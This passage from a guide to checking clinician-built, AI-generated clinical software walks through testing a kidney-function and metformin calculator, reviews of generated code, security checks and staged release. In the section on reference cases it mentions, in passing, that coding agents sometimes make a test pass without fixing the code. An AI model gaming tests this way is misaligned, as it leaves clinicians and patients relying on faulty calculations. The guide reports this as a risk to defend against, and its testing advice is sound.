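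The hospital is also responsible, particularly if it approved the tool or knew that staff relied on it. VIBE-HI requires a named owner at every tier. The Orange tier requires two, one clinical and one from engineering, because a clinician who can't explain the code may be able to answer a complaint but not fix the fault. The owner must also still work at the hospital. If the doctor who built the tool has left and it runs on that doctor's personal account, the hospital may be unable to correct it or take it offline.

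## Tests that catch wrong clinical calculations

The owner of a clinician-built calculator needs evidence that its answers are right, and a clinician can gather most of it without reading code. This takes a specification and a set of carefully chosen patients whose right answers come from outside the program. In the page that estimates kidney function and advises on metformin, for example, using the wrong constant for men (0.7 instead of 0.9) makes the eGFR 26% too low for any man with a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL or more, though the page still looks normal.

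### A specification taken from the published equation

Laboratories that adopt the 2021 kidney equation can start from the National Kidney Foundation's *Example request or ticket to the information technology (IT) team*, a ready-made form that sets out the units, the minimum age, the rounding and a list of test patients. A specification for the metformin page could borrow much of it:

1. The user enters creatinine as a number and chooses mg/dL or µmol/L. The page accepts 0.2 to 15 mg/dL, or 18 to 1,326 µmol/L, and divides µmol/L by 88.4.
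2. The user enters an age in whole years, from 18 to 110.
3. The user chooses female or male, and neither is preset.
4. The page calculates the eGFR with the 2021 CKD-EPI equation and shows it as a whole number, or as "<5" or ">150" outside that range.
5. It compares the unrounded eGFR with the limits for metformin. Below 30, the patient must not take it. From 30 to 45, starting is not recommended. Above 45, the patient can start.
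6. If an entry is missing, unreadable or out of range, the page shows a message and gives no eGFR or advice.

The form supplies the equation, the minimum age, the whole numbers and the range of 5 to 150, subject to the laboratory director's approval. A hospital would have to choose the other limits. No number is valid in both units under the creatinine ranges above, so the page will always reject the entry if the user picks the wrong unit.

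The form also raises the question of what to do when a patient's sex at birth differs from the sex recorded elsewhere. A builder might never think to ask a model this. The software could withhold the result or show the male and female values side by side. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.5, the male value is 53 and the female value is 40, and only the male value allows metformin to be started. Doctors have to decide what the software should do before anyone can test it.

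### Reference cases and a second calculator

A reference case is a patient for whom the tester already has the correct answer from an independent source. The National Kidney Foundation publishes eight reference cases with numerical answers, and the form recommends running them before a laboratory starts using its calculation. The last column below shows the results the page would give if it used the wrong constant for men.

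| Age | Sex | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Correct eGFR | eGFR with the wrong constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Male | 0.90 | 127 | 94 |
| 18 | Male | 0.91 | 125 | 93 |
| 18 | Female | 0.70 | 128 | 128 |
| 18 | Female | 0.71 | 126 | 126 |
| 90 | Male | 0.50 | 97 | 90 |
| 90 | Male | 1.50 | 44 | 33 |
| 90 | Female | 0.50 | 89 | 89 |
| 90 | Female | 1.50 | 33 | 33 |

All four men fail and all four women pass, which suggests the error is in how the code handles men. The Foundation chose these patients carefully. At creatinine values of 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women, the curve changes slope and both creatinine terms equal 1, so the result depends only on age, sex and the constant 142. The same cases would also catch code that still uses the 2009 equation, which gives 124 for the first patient.

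The table provides expected results that are independent of the code and the model that wrote it. Because these results are public, a coding agent may have access to them, and agents sometimes make a test pass without fixing the code. The builder should therefore withhold a few test patients from the agent.

A spreadsheet can supply as many extra cases as the builder wants. With the age in cell A2 and the creatinine in mg/dL in B2, this formula gives a man's eGFR:

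`=142*MIN(B2/0.9,1)^-0.302*MAX(B2/0.9,1)^-1.2*0.9938^A2`

For a woman, the formula uses 0.7 instead of 0.9 and −0.241 instead of −0.302, and multiplies the result by 1.012. The builder should type the formula from the Foundation's page, because a copy from the chatbot could contain the same mistake as the code.

This calculator has so few inputs that a computer can try every combination. There are 93 ages from 18 to 110, two sexes, and 1,481 creatinine values from 0.20 to 15.00 in steps of 0.01, or 275,466 combinations. The builder could ask the model for a file of the page's results for all of them and compare it with the spreadsheet. That would expose any error in a constant large enough to change a displayed number. The file has to come from the same code that runs the page, so it is worth entering a dozen of its rows on the page by hand to check that the results match.

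Comparison with a trusted calculator, such as the Foundation's online version, works the same way and needs no formula. It would have caught the QRISK2 error in English general practices. However, a disagreement doesn't show which calculator is wrong. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* makes this point about laboratory software, where a second program is often hard to find. There are many kidney calculators, but they use different equations. If an app gives 40 and the page gives 43 for the same 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.8, the app may simply be using the 2009 version. The tester then has to go back to the specification and work out the answer by hand.

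### Values at the limits and entries to refuse

The reference cases check the number but not the advice. To test the advice, the builder needs patients just on either side of each limit, and the spreadsheet can find them. For a man of 60, they are:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Unrounded eGFR | Number on the page | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 | 45.26 | 45 | Can start |
| 1.72 | 44.95 | 45 | Starting not recommended |
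| 2.40 | 30.13 | 30 | Starting not recommended |
| 2.41 | 29.98 | 30 | Must not take |

A page that rounds the eGFR before checking the limits gets the first and last of these wrong. The specification is also awkward, because two men in the table have "45" on the screen but get different advice. The hospital could have the page show decimals near a limit, or base the advice on the whole number that laboratories report. If it bases the advice on the whole number, it becomes important to specify what happens at exactly 45, because every result from 44.5 up to 45.5 would then count as 45.

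Tests of refusal use entries that should produce no result at all. The Foundation's table includes several, marked "do not calculate", for patients under 18 and for missing information. The metformin page needs at least these:

- an age of 17, and a blank age
- a blank sex, and "F" if the page lets users type it
- a creatinine of 0, a blank creatinine, and 150 with the unit set to mg/dL
- a creatinine of "1,5", as much of Europe writes it

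Few builders would try entering a number with a decimal comma. JavaScript, the language most web pages run on, has a common way of reading numbers that stops at the first character that doesn't fit. It would read a creatinine of "1,5" as 1, giving a 60-year-old man an eGFR of 86 instead of 53. The software could either accept the comma as a decimal point or show a message asking for a full stop, but the specification should include the choice.

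### Relations that must hold for any patient

Some tests don't require the tester to know the right answer. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the program on one patient, changes an input, runs it again and checks whether the result changed as expected. The method goes back to a 1998 report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), which proposed using each successful test to design the next one. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that once someone has stated how a change in the input should affect the result, a computer can check that relation on any number of patients.

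One relation to test in the kidney calculator is that a higher creatinine must give a lower eGFR. This would catch code that divides where it should multiply. Another is that the same blood test must give the same result in either unit. For a 60-year-old man, 1.5 mg/dL and 132.6 µmol/L should both give an eGFR of 53. If the code used a conversion factor of 84.8 instead of 88.4, the second entry would give 50 and the test would fail.

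The page with the wrong constant for men passes both of these tests, because its results still fall as creatinine rises, though from a lower starting point, and its unit conversion is correct.

A relation between the sexes does catch it. Above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation for a man and the equation for a woman of the same age differ only in the constants 0.9 and 0.7 and in the factor of 1.012. Dividing the woman's result by the man's therefore gives the same ratio whatever the age and creatinine:

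(0.7/0.9)^1.2 × 1.012 = 0.740 × 1.012 ≈ 0.75

If a page uses 0.7 as the creatinine constant for both sexes in the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, the constants cancel, and a woman's estimated GFR is 1.012 times that of a man with the same age and creatinine. For 60-year-olds with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the faulty page gives 40 mL/min/1.73 m² for a woman and 39 for a man.

A doctor could have written a looser version of this test without seeing the equation. Women have less muscle on average and so make less creatinine, so the same blood creatinine level points to weaker kidneys in a woman. Her eGFR should be clearly lower than the man's, but the faulty page makes it slightly higher. Clinical knowledge like this is a good source of relations to test. If a builder asks the model to suggest relations from the code instead, it may give the faulty ratio, 1.012, as the expected one.

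Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how well such tests work on generated optimization models, which are programs that look for the best plan within a set of limits. A hospital might use one to fit operations into theatre time. The tests check, for example, that a bigger budget never makes the plan worse. They raised no false alarms on 326 models known to be correct, while an earlier method, which flagged a model if its answer barely moved, wrongly flagged 54.9%. The tests detected 56.1% of the main kinds of planted error.

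Li and Hai also proved which errors such tests can't detect. If one number is wrong by a consistent factor, no test that varies only that number will detect the error, but swapping two items that should be interchangeable can reveal it. The kidney fault is similar, because varying the creatinine shows nothing odd but switching the sex does.

The tests avoid false alarms only when the meaning of each number in the problem is known. Li and Hai had a language model extract these meanings, then checked the flagged programs whose final value was correct. Only 23.2% of those flags came from real defects, though a later refinement removed most of the false alarms. If a clinician lets a model choose the relations to test, some of them are likely to be wrong.

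None of these comparisons can detect an error that scales every result equally. Such an error can be harmless in planning software, because the best plan stays the best, but not in a calculator with fixed limits. If someone typed 124 instead of 142 in the kidney equation, every patient's eGFR would be 13% too low. The page would still pass all three relations, although the reference cases would catch the error.

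### The arithmetic of random patients

Once any result can be checked against a spreadsheet or a relation, a computer can generate thousands of random patients and test the code on them. The rarer a fault is, the more likely these tests are to miss it. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that a test with *n* random patients misses it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Patients the fault affects | Chance that 300 random cases miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
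|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

If a program passes all 300 random test cases, we can be 95% confident that it fails for no more than about 1% of patients, by the same 3/*n* rule used for injury reports. A clinic that sees 100 patients a week could still get about one wrong result a week.

The limit holds only for patients like those in the sample. Testing 300 records from a diabetes clinic gives little evidence of how the page will behave for 18-year-olds or patients on dialysis. Samples of invented patients have their own bias. Suppose the computer picks creatinine values evenly between 0.5 and 15 mg/dL for a man of 60. Only about 7% of them will give an eGFR between 30 and 60, where most decisions about metformin arise, and nearly all the rest will describe severe kidney failure. It would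 be better to draw half the cases from near the eGFR cutoffs. Random testing also won't show how the page handles "F" unless someone includes that input.

Property-based testing checks whether a program follows a stated rule when run on invented inputs, and language models can write such tests. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared them with ordinary tests, which list specific inputs and answers, in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote both kinds for 16 short programs with known faults in unusual cases. Each kind found 11 of the faults and the two together found 13, so it helps to use both. The sample is tiny, and the faulty programs were a benchmark's reference solutions, not code written by a model.

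*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Models wrote property-based tests for ten large programs, including compilers and databases, and took most of the rules they tested from the documentation. The tests found 65 new bugs that the programs' maintainers confirmed. Most of the bugs that the researchers reported caused wrong results without a crash. In compilers, older tools that feed programs random input found 23 crashes, while the models' tests found 4.

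Some documented rules were hard to test because the program's output didn't show the relevant behaviour. If the metformin page displayed only "can start", for example, a tester couldn't check the ratio between a woman's result and a man's, and would see the effect of the wrong constant only in patients whose advice it changed.

### Planting faults on purpose

A program can pass its test suite because it is correct or because the tests are weak. In mutation testing, the tester checks for weak tests by deliberately planting one fault in a copy of the program and running the whole suite. If no test fails, the suite would also miss that fault in the real program.

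The table shows which of seven planted faults the tests so far would catch. The relations are the three described above, and the tester has tried the units relation only on a man.

| Planted fault | Eight reference cases | Four cases at the limits | Refusal tests | Three relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 instead of 0.9 for men | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 124 instead of 142 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
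| Exponent −1.209 instead of −1.200 | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 84.8 instead of 88.4 for µmol/L | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "F" treated as male | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Rounding before checking the limits | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Men's constant used for women, but only in µmol/L | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The exponent −1.209 belongs to the 2009 equation. Using it changes the results so little that all eight reference cases still round to the same values. But it lowers the eGFR of the man with a creatinine of 2.40 from 30.13 to 29.87, which changes the advice he receives.

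None of the tests catches the last fault. It could easily happen in practice, because the National Kidney Foundation also publishes the equation with separate constants for µmol/L (61.88 for women and 79.56 for men), and a model might write separate code for that version. A woman of 60 with a creatinine of 132.6 µmol/L would get an eGFR of 54 instead of 40, and her doctor would read on the page that she can start metformin. Running the units test on a woman as well catches this fault.

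A builder who can't program can ask a coding agent to make the damaged copies, as long as nobody mistakes one for the real page. Letting the agent write the tests as well is riskier. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 programs and asked for a full set of tests for each. They then ran the tests on versions with planted faults, about 74 per program.

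| Agent's model | Planted faults caught | Tests that were themselves correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% |

Almost all the tests by the best agents were correct, but a builder could run a long list of them and still miss half the faults. The agents tended to check the main function and leave out combinations of inputs. In one case, a command was supposed to search several files, but a planted fault made it search only the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one file, so it missed the fault. Testing µmol/L only with a male patient is the same kind of omission. Pooling the tests of three agents raised the share of faults caught from 54% to only 59%.

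When Egashira and colleagues replaced their detailed specification with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. These were command-line programs with a median of about 7,000 lines, so agents would probably do better on a small calculator. But a one-sentence request leaves out far more than the developers' documentation did.

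Planted faults that the tests miss are useful because each one points to a missing test. In *LoLBench* (2026), the original tests for a set of large software projects caught 61% of 1,688 planted faults. The researchers then had agents write new tests for the missed faults, which raised the share to 96%. That figure overstates the gain because the agents knew which faults they had to catch, but writing tests for missed faults is a sensible way for a builder to use an agent.

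Mutation testing is poorly suited to finding errors already in a program, which is an important limitation for generated code. It starts from a program that passes all its tests and checks whether they fail when the program is changed. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied more than 100,000 tests that 11 models had written for Java programs with real bugs. They found mutation scores informative for comparing models when the original code was correct. They consider the method inapplicable for finding a bug already present, because the tests that expose it fail at the start and have to be left out. Tests that a model derived from the faulty kidney code could therefore catch every planted fault and still require the wrong value, 0.7, for men.

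### Formal verification

Tests try particular inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. Someone writes the specification in a precise logical language, a person or a model writes the program and often a proof, and separate software checks each step of the proof. A single proof that the kidney code matches the published equation for all adults would rule out the wrong constant, the swapped digits and the old exponent.

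Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, applied this to a medical device. Their project is equipping a vehicle for mobile care, where new devices have to join the network without a programmer on hand. They started with a pulse oximeter, which clips on a finger and measures pulse and blood oxygen. It sends readings in its own format, while the rest of the system uses FHIR, a standard format for health records.

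Samplawski and Cobb had language models propose translation programs, and a theorem prover called PVS accepted or rejected each one. They ran the process ten times, each with 20 rounds in which the models saw earlier attempts and their scores. Every run produced a proven translation, which a separate tool could then convert into ordinary code for the vehicle. On average, 37.4% of the programs passed, the first success took about ten minutes and cost about 18 cents, and a full run took 43 minutes and cost 87 cents.

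The proof guarantees that the output always has the right format, which is useful because a malformed record could get lost or stop another program. But the published formats would still allow clinical errors. The oximeter can report an oxygen saturation between 88 and 100, or 127, which presumably means that it has no reading. The target format requires a number for saturation but sets no upper limit, so a program could pass on "127%", or put the pulse rate in the saturation field, and still satisfy it. The format also requires a patient identifier, which the oximeter doesn't send, and accepts any text as one. To rule these errors out, somebody who knows what the numbers mean would have to add rules to the specification, such as "if the reading is marked invalid, send no saturation".

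*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that writing the specification is now harder than writing the code. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. When the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, the share of problems solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%, but when the model had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. The rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

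A model given faulty code when writing a specification may also copy the fault into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes cases where the checker accepted a wrong program because the specification matched the code instead of the written requirement. For the kidney page, the result would be a valid proof that the code uses 0.7 for men.

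A program can be "verified" without any check that its results are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of short programming tasks. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The earlier work's prompt hadn't asked for such a statement. Vempaty and colleagues then used a stricter method that always ties the proof to a specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs in one collection and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. A specification can also be too weak to catch errors. For example, a program that returned an eGFR of 0 for every patient would pass if the specification required only that eGFR never be negative.

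The method also takes expertise that few clinics have. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add the annotations that the proof tool VeriFast needs to 303 C functions, and 31.4% passed. Most of the mistakes came from poor knowledge of the tool. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now old, so current models may do much better. Fan and colleagues also cite an Amazon system that took experts four person-years to verify.

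A small calculator rarely needs formal methods. Comparing its results for all 275,466 combinations with an independent spreadsheet already covers every input in mg/dL that the specification allows, to two decimal places. Formal methods make more sense for software with too many possible inputs to test, such as a program that controls an infusion pump.

Neither a proof nor a complete comparison can show that the specification is right for the patient. According to the National Kidney Foundation, 80% to 90% of eGFR results fall within 30% of directly measured kidney function. NIDDK says the 2021 equation overestimates kidney function by about 4% on average in people who aren't Black and underestimates it by about 4% in people who are. Creatinine is also a poor guide to kidney function in bodybuilders, vegans and people who have lost a limb, because their muscle mass or diet changes how much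 of it they make. A page with correct code could show an eGFR of 53 for a man with an amputated leg whose kidney function is well below that, and only a clinician who knows about the amputation would think to order a different test.

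## Code review, security checks and staged release

A program that passes every calculation test can still expose patient records to strangers, lose data, or hide a unit of measurement on a small screen. Before staff rely on the program, a hospital team needs to have someone else read the code, needs to check its security, and should introduce it gradually. For software that mainly stores records, these steps are most of the work of preparing it for use. One example is the radioactive seed inventory program that medical physicists built at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, since only a small part of it performs calculations.

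### The seed inventory

*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes an application that tracks each batch of seeds from delivery to implant or disposal and stores a measurement of its strength. A physicist with no web development experience had Claude Code write all of it, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each feature, the physicist asked for a plan in plain language, corrected and approved it, let the agent write the code, and then tried the feature as a user would. The first prototype took about 15 minutes, and the finished version took about 13 hours of work and 115 prompts over nine days.

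The team had written down eight requirements before starting, including a log of every change and a password for the settings. The software met all eight in manual tests.

Five people who knew both the new and old applications rated them on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, where scores above 68 are above average. The median was 95 for the new application and 32.5 for the old one. This is good evidence that one small department found the new application easier to use, but it is no evidence that the stored records are correct, because a batch recorded with the wrong activity would be just as easy to find.

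Wang and colleagues also counted the code's lines and files, ran ESLint, a tool that flags common mistakes in JavaScript, and calculated cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate routes through a piece of code. Code with no branches scores 1, and each "if" adds one. These measurements can show a reviewer how much there is to read and which parts are tangled. But a formula with a wrong number in it has the same complexity as the correct one, and Wang and colleagues warn that the measurements do not establish that the program works correctly. They state that no outside software engineer reviewed the code and that they had no automated tests.

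In a further trial, three colleagues with little coding experience made four changes to the application, each in one or two prompts and under ten minutes. One change added an error message for when the program can't open its data file, which the finished version had evidently lacked. Another altered the equation for radioactive decay without anyone having to read the code. The trial shows that the department no longer depends on one person to modify its software, but not whether the modifications leave everything else working. Wang and colleagues say that long-term maintenance remains untested. They limit their conclusions to low-risk tools like this one and exclude software that calculates radiation doses.

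### What a second reader looks for

The reviewer needs the specification and should be someone who can read code and did not build the program. In the seed inventory, the reviewer could start with the decay equation. Iodine-125 loses half its activity in about 59 days and palladium-103 in about 17, so after 30 days an iodine seed has 70% left and a palladium seed 29%. The reviewer would check that the code uses the right half-life for each of the five seed models, and what happens when someone adds a sixth. If the code treats every unlisted model as iodine, a new palladium seed would appear more than twice as strong as it is after 30 days.

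The reviewer next checks what the program does when something fails, because code that catches an error and carries on can hide a missing file or a misspelt name. The reviewer then looks for passwords and keys in the code and for permission checks that run only on the user's computer. In the seed inventory, the requirement was that users can't edit the log through the application, so a reviewer would check whether someone could edit the data file directly. Any code that matches no requirement also needs an explanation.

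Reading the code can reveal faults that the tests miss. The kidney page passed all the calculation tests even though it used the men's constant for women when the units were µmol/L, and only then. A reader comparing the code with the published equation would see 79.56 where 61.88 should be.

### How long a reviewer stays effective

Most of the evidence on reading speed is old and concerns code that people wrote. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises a study of 2,500 reviews by 50 Cisco developers. The study ended in 2006. The article recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The company that analysed the data sells the review software Cisco used, but other research also links slower reading to finding more errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites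 a study in which inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour and in 0.6% when they read 200. Reviewers may also slow down because they have found something, so speed probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

A reviewer can read the code for a small dose calculator in one session. At 400 lines an hour, an application of 10,000 lines would take 25 hours to review, nearly twice as long as the seed inventory took to build. A hospital with little engineering time could have the reviewer read only the calculations, the permission checks and the code that changes records, and accept that the rest will go unread.

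Small changes also help. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews from Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security fault with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss the fault when a change touched many folders or they had many reviews to do. A coding agent can edit dozens of files in response to one request, so the builder should ask for one feature at a time, as the physicist did after the first prototype.

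### People checking generated code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Although the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate was 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers, but those groups had only six and seven people.

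Confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had caught the fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it. They spent about 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 6 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. These participants were supervising an agent, so their position was closer to a builder's than to an independent reviewer's. The result is still a reason to ask reviewers for evidence as well as approval, such as the inputs they tried and the lines they compared with the specification.

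Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not make them more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reading human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements suggested that they inspected it no more closely. The study did not measure how many faults they found.

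### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AI reviewers have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that somebody later fixed. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, for about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%.

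Human reviewers had caught half the bugs in this test at the time and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs they missed, so the reviewers and the model together would have caught 82.1%. This is a good argument for using both, though together they would still have missed nearly one bug in five.

The models' performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines alone, and finding the others took knowledge of the project. Hospital software is likely to have the same problem, since the right answer may depend on a local formulary or a clinic's own rules. In another test, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best AI reviewers detected only about a third of known defects. The two tests used different bugs and scoring, and neither gives a rate that a hospital could expect.

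*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on code that has already passed its tests. It used 90 repairs that coding agents had made to Django, a popular package for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong repairs at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort, and two smaller models accepted slightly more at high effort. About 9% of reviews of correct repairs raised false alarms.

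For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. This weakens the 45% as a measure of the model's ability, but a clinic with an incomplete specification has the same problem, because its reviewers can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down. Shen and Zhang also work for a company whose product uses AI to review code.

In the American system for coding diagnoses, a code for the cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted a breach of this rule in a short program and had four AI tools each review the program five times without a specification. All 20 reviews missed the fault, while a test based on the written rule caught it. The experiment was very small, and Zietsman wrote the test knowing where the fault was. Still, pasting the specification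 into a review request takes almost no effort.

The order of the human and AI reviews may matter too. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who started from a GPT-4 review concentrated on the places it mentioned and caught a larger number of trivial problems, but no additional serious ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but reviewers may still focus on whatever an AI review mentions. A human reviewer should therefore finish reading the code before opening the AI's review.

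The builder also should not accept every suggestion from an AI reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the changes that AI agents suggested, well below the rate for human suggestions, and the AI suggestions they adopted made the code longer and more complex.

### Static analysis

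Static analysis tools inspect code for known faults without running it, and many are free. They are good at finding injection faults, like the one in the booking system's surname search, because the dangerous pattern is the same in every program and a single rule can detect it.

*SWE-chat* (2026) used the tool Semgrep to count new security faults in each change to real projects. Vibe-coded changes added 0.47 faults per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes that people made alone. The comparison is rough because the projects and tasks weren't matched, and the count includes only faults that Semgrep can recognise.

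Missing ownership checks are much harder for these tools to detect. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and another leading tool, CodeQL, on software with 30 real access control faults, and neither found any of them. This is because code that fetches an invoice by its number is correct if all users share their invoices but dangerous if each invoice belongs to one customer, and the tools have no way to determine which is the case.

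An AI agent can work out from the rest of the code which users should see which data, but it needs direction. An agent with no set procedure found 3 of the 30 faults. Duarte and colleagues then had agents list every address the application responds to and examine them one at a time, and these agents found 19. Another model confirmed only about half of all the problems the agents reported. As with the AI audits by Deng and colleagues, someone with security knowledge has to sort the real faults from the rest.

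Static analysis also misses many arithmetic errors. *Broken by Default* (2026) used mathematical proof to identify 90 security faults in generated code, many of them calculations whose result could be too large for the memory reserved for it, much like the Therac-25's counter. A set of standard tools found two of the 90. The comparison is harsh on those tools because the faults were of a kind that suits a proof tool, but it does show that code can pass static analysis and still contain calculation errors.

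Code can break many coding rules and still give correct results. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for safety-critical systems. Each chatbot's code broke the rules between 13 and 67 times, often in minor ways such as leaving a variable unused. A hospital should therefore treat a code scanner's report as a list of places to check for errors.

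### Borrowed components

In the seed inventory project, Claude Code installed packages on its own as it carried out each plan. A software bill of materials lists the name and exact version of every package in a program, including packages that other packages depend on. HealthTech's *5 Questions About Vibe Coding Security Risks for Healthcare* (2026) warns that AI coding tools make this list much longer. It also advises having a programmer look at any app that a nurse or administrator builds before colleagues use it.

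Because models sometimes invent package names, the first check is whether each name exists in the official registry for its programming language. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a program that extracts the package names from generated code, flags those that look invented, and prompts the model to try again. An attacker may have registered an invented name, so the team should also check the package's age, its maintainer and how widely it is used, and look up its version in public lists of known vulnerabilities. A hospital can save time by keeping its own list of approved packages.

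These checks can't find a weakness that nobody has reported yet, or a fault in how the program uses a sound package. For example, a date package that works correctly will still swap the day and month if the generated code gives it the wrong date format.

### The two-account trial

Trying one user's account on another user's records is the most direct way to find the fault that static analysis misses. The US cybersecurity agency and its partners warned organisations about this fault in CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023). For the clinic's booking system, the trial would go like this:

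1. The tester creates two made-up patients, numbers 9001 and 9002, each with a login and one appointment.
2. The tester logs in as patient 9001, opens the appointment and finds that number in the request. It may be visible in the browser's address bar, but often someone has to use the browser's developer tools.
3. Still logged in as 9001, the tester changes the number to 9002 and sends the request again. The system should refuse.
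4. The tester tries to change and delete the other patient's appointment in the same way, then repeats everything after logging out.

Staff accounts need the same testing. In the seed inventory, a tester with an ordinary account would try to change a calibration setting that only administrators should control.

The method works on real websites. In *403 Forbidden?*, El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock opened two accounts on each of 100 live sites and swapped identifiers between them. They confirmed 19 faults on seven of the sites. They used only their own accounts, so they never accessed a stranger's data, and a hospital should do the same.

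The trial covers only the requests that someone makes. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that tests of a running application reach only what that installation exposes, so a forgotten page for exporting all appointments could remain open. A list of every address in the code and who may use it would show the tester what is left to try. The trial also can't reveal a leaked password or a harmful package.

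### Staged release

After all these checks, the program still hasn't been used with real patients or by busy staff. The team can limit the damage from any remaining fault by introducing the program in four stages.

In the first stage, the program runs on the computers where staff will eventually use it, but only with invented patients, including the awkward cases from the specification. The security checks belong in this stage, before any real record is entered. The practice that Brunner described skipped this stage, so its first security test was on real records.

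In the second stage, the program runs beside the existing method with its results hidden from clinicians. For the metformin page, doctors would keep using the laboratory's eGFR while a colleague entered the same blood results into the page and compared the outputs. Hiding the results protects patients if the program is wrong, and it keeps the comparison fair, since a doctor who has seen the page's advice may follow it. When the two methods disagree, someone has to find out why, because the old method may be wrong. This stage uses real patient data, so it needs the hospital's privacy approval first.

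Memorial Sloan Kettering was running both the old and new inventory systems when the five users rated them. A team running two systems can enter each batch in both and compare the records every week.

A small supervised pilot comes next. Two or three doctors might use the page in one clinic for a month, with someone recalculating every result before the doctors act on it. The pilot can reveal problems that a hidden comparison can't, such as a doctor misreading the unit or entering the date for the wrong eye. The team should decide beforehand what would stop the pilot, and one unexplained wrong recommendation would be a reasonable limit.

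Checking has to continue in the last stage, wider use, because the earlier stages involve too few patients to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in a small pilot, but it would affect about five people a year in a clinic that sees 100 patients a week.

Monitoring can be simple. Someone could run the National Kidney Foundation's eight reference cases through the live page every week and recalculate a random sample of real results. They could also investigate any sudden change in the share of patients whom the page rules out for metformin. The program should store its version number, the inputs and the answer for each use. This creates more privacy problems than storing nothing, but the hospital needs these records to trace the affected patients if a fault comes to light.

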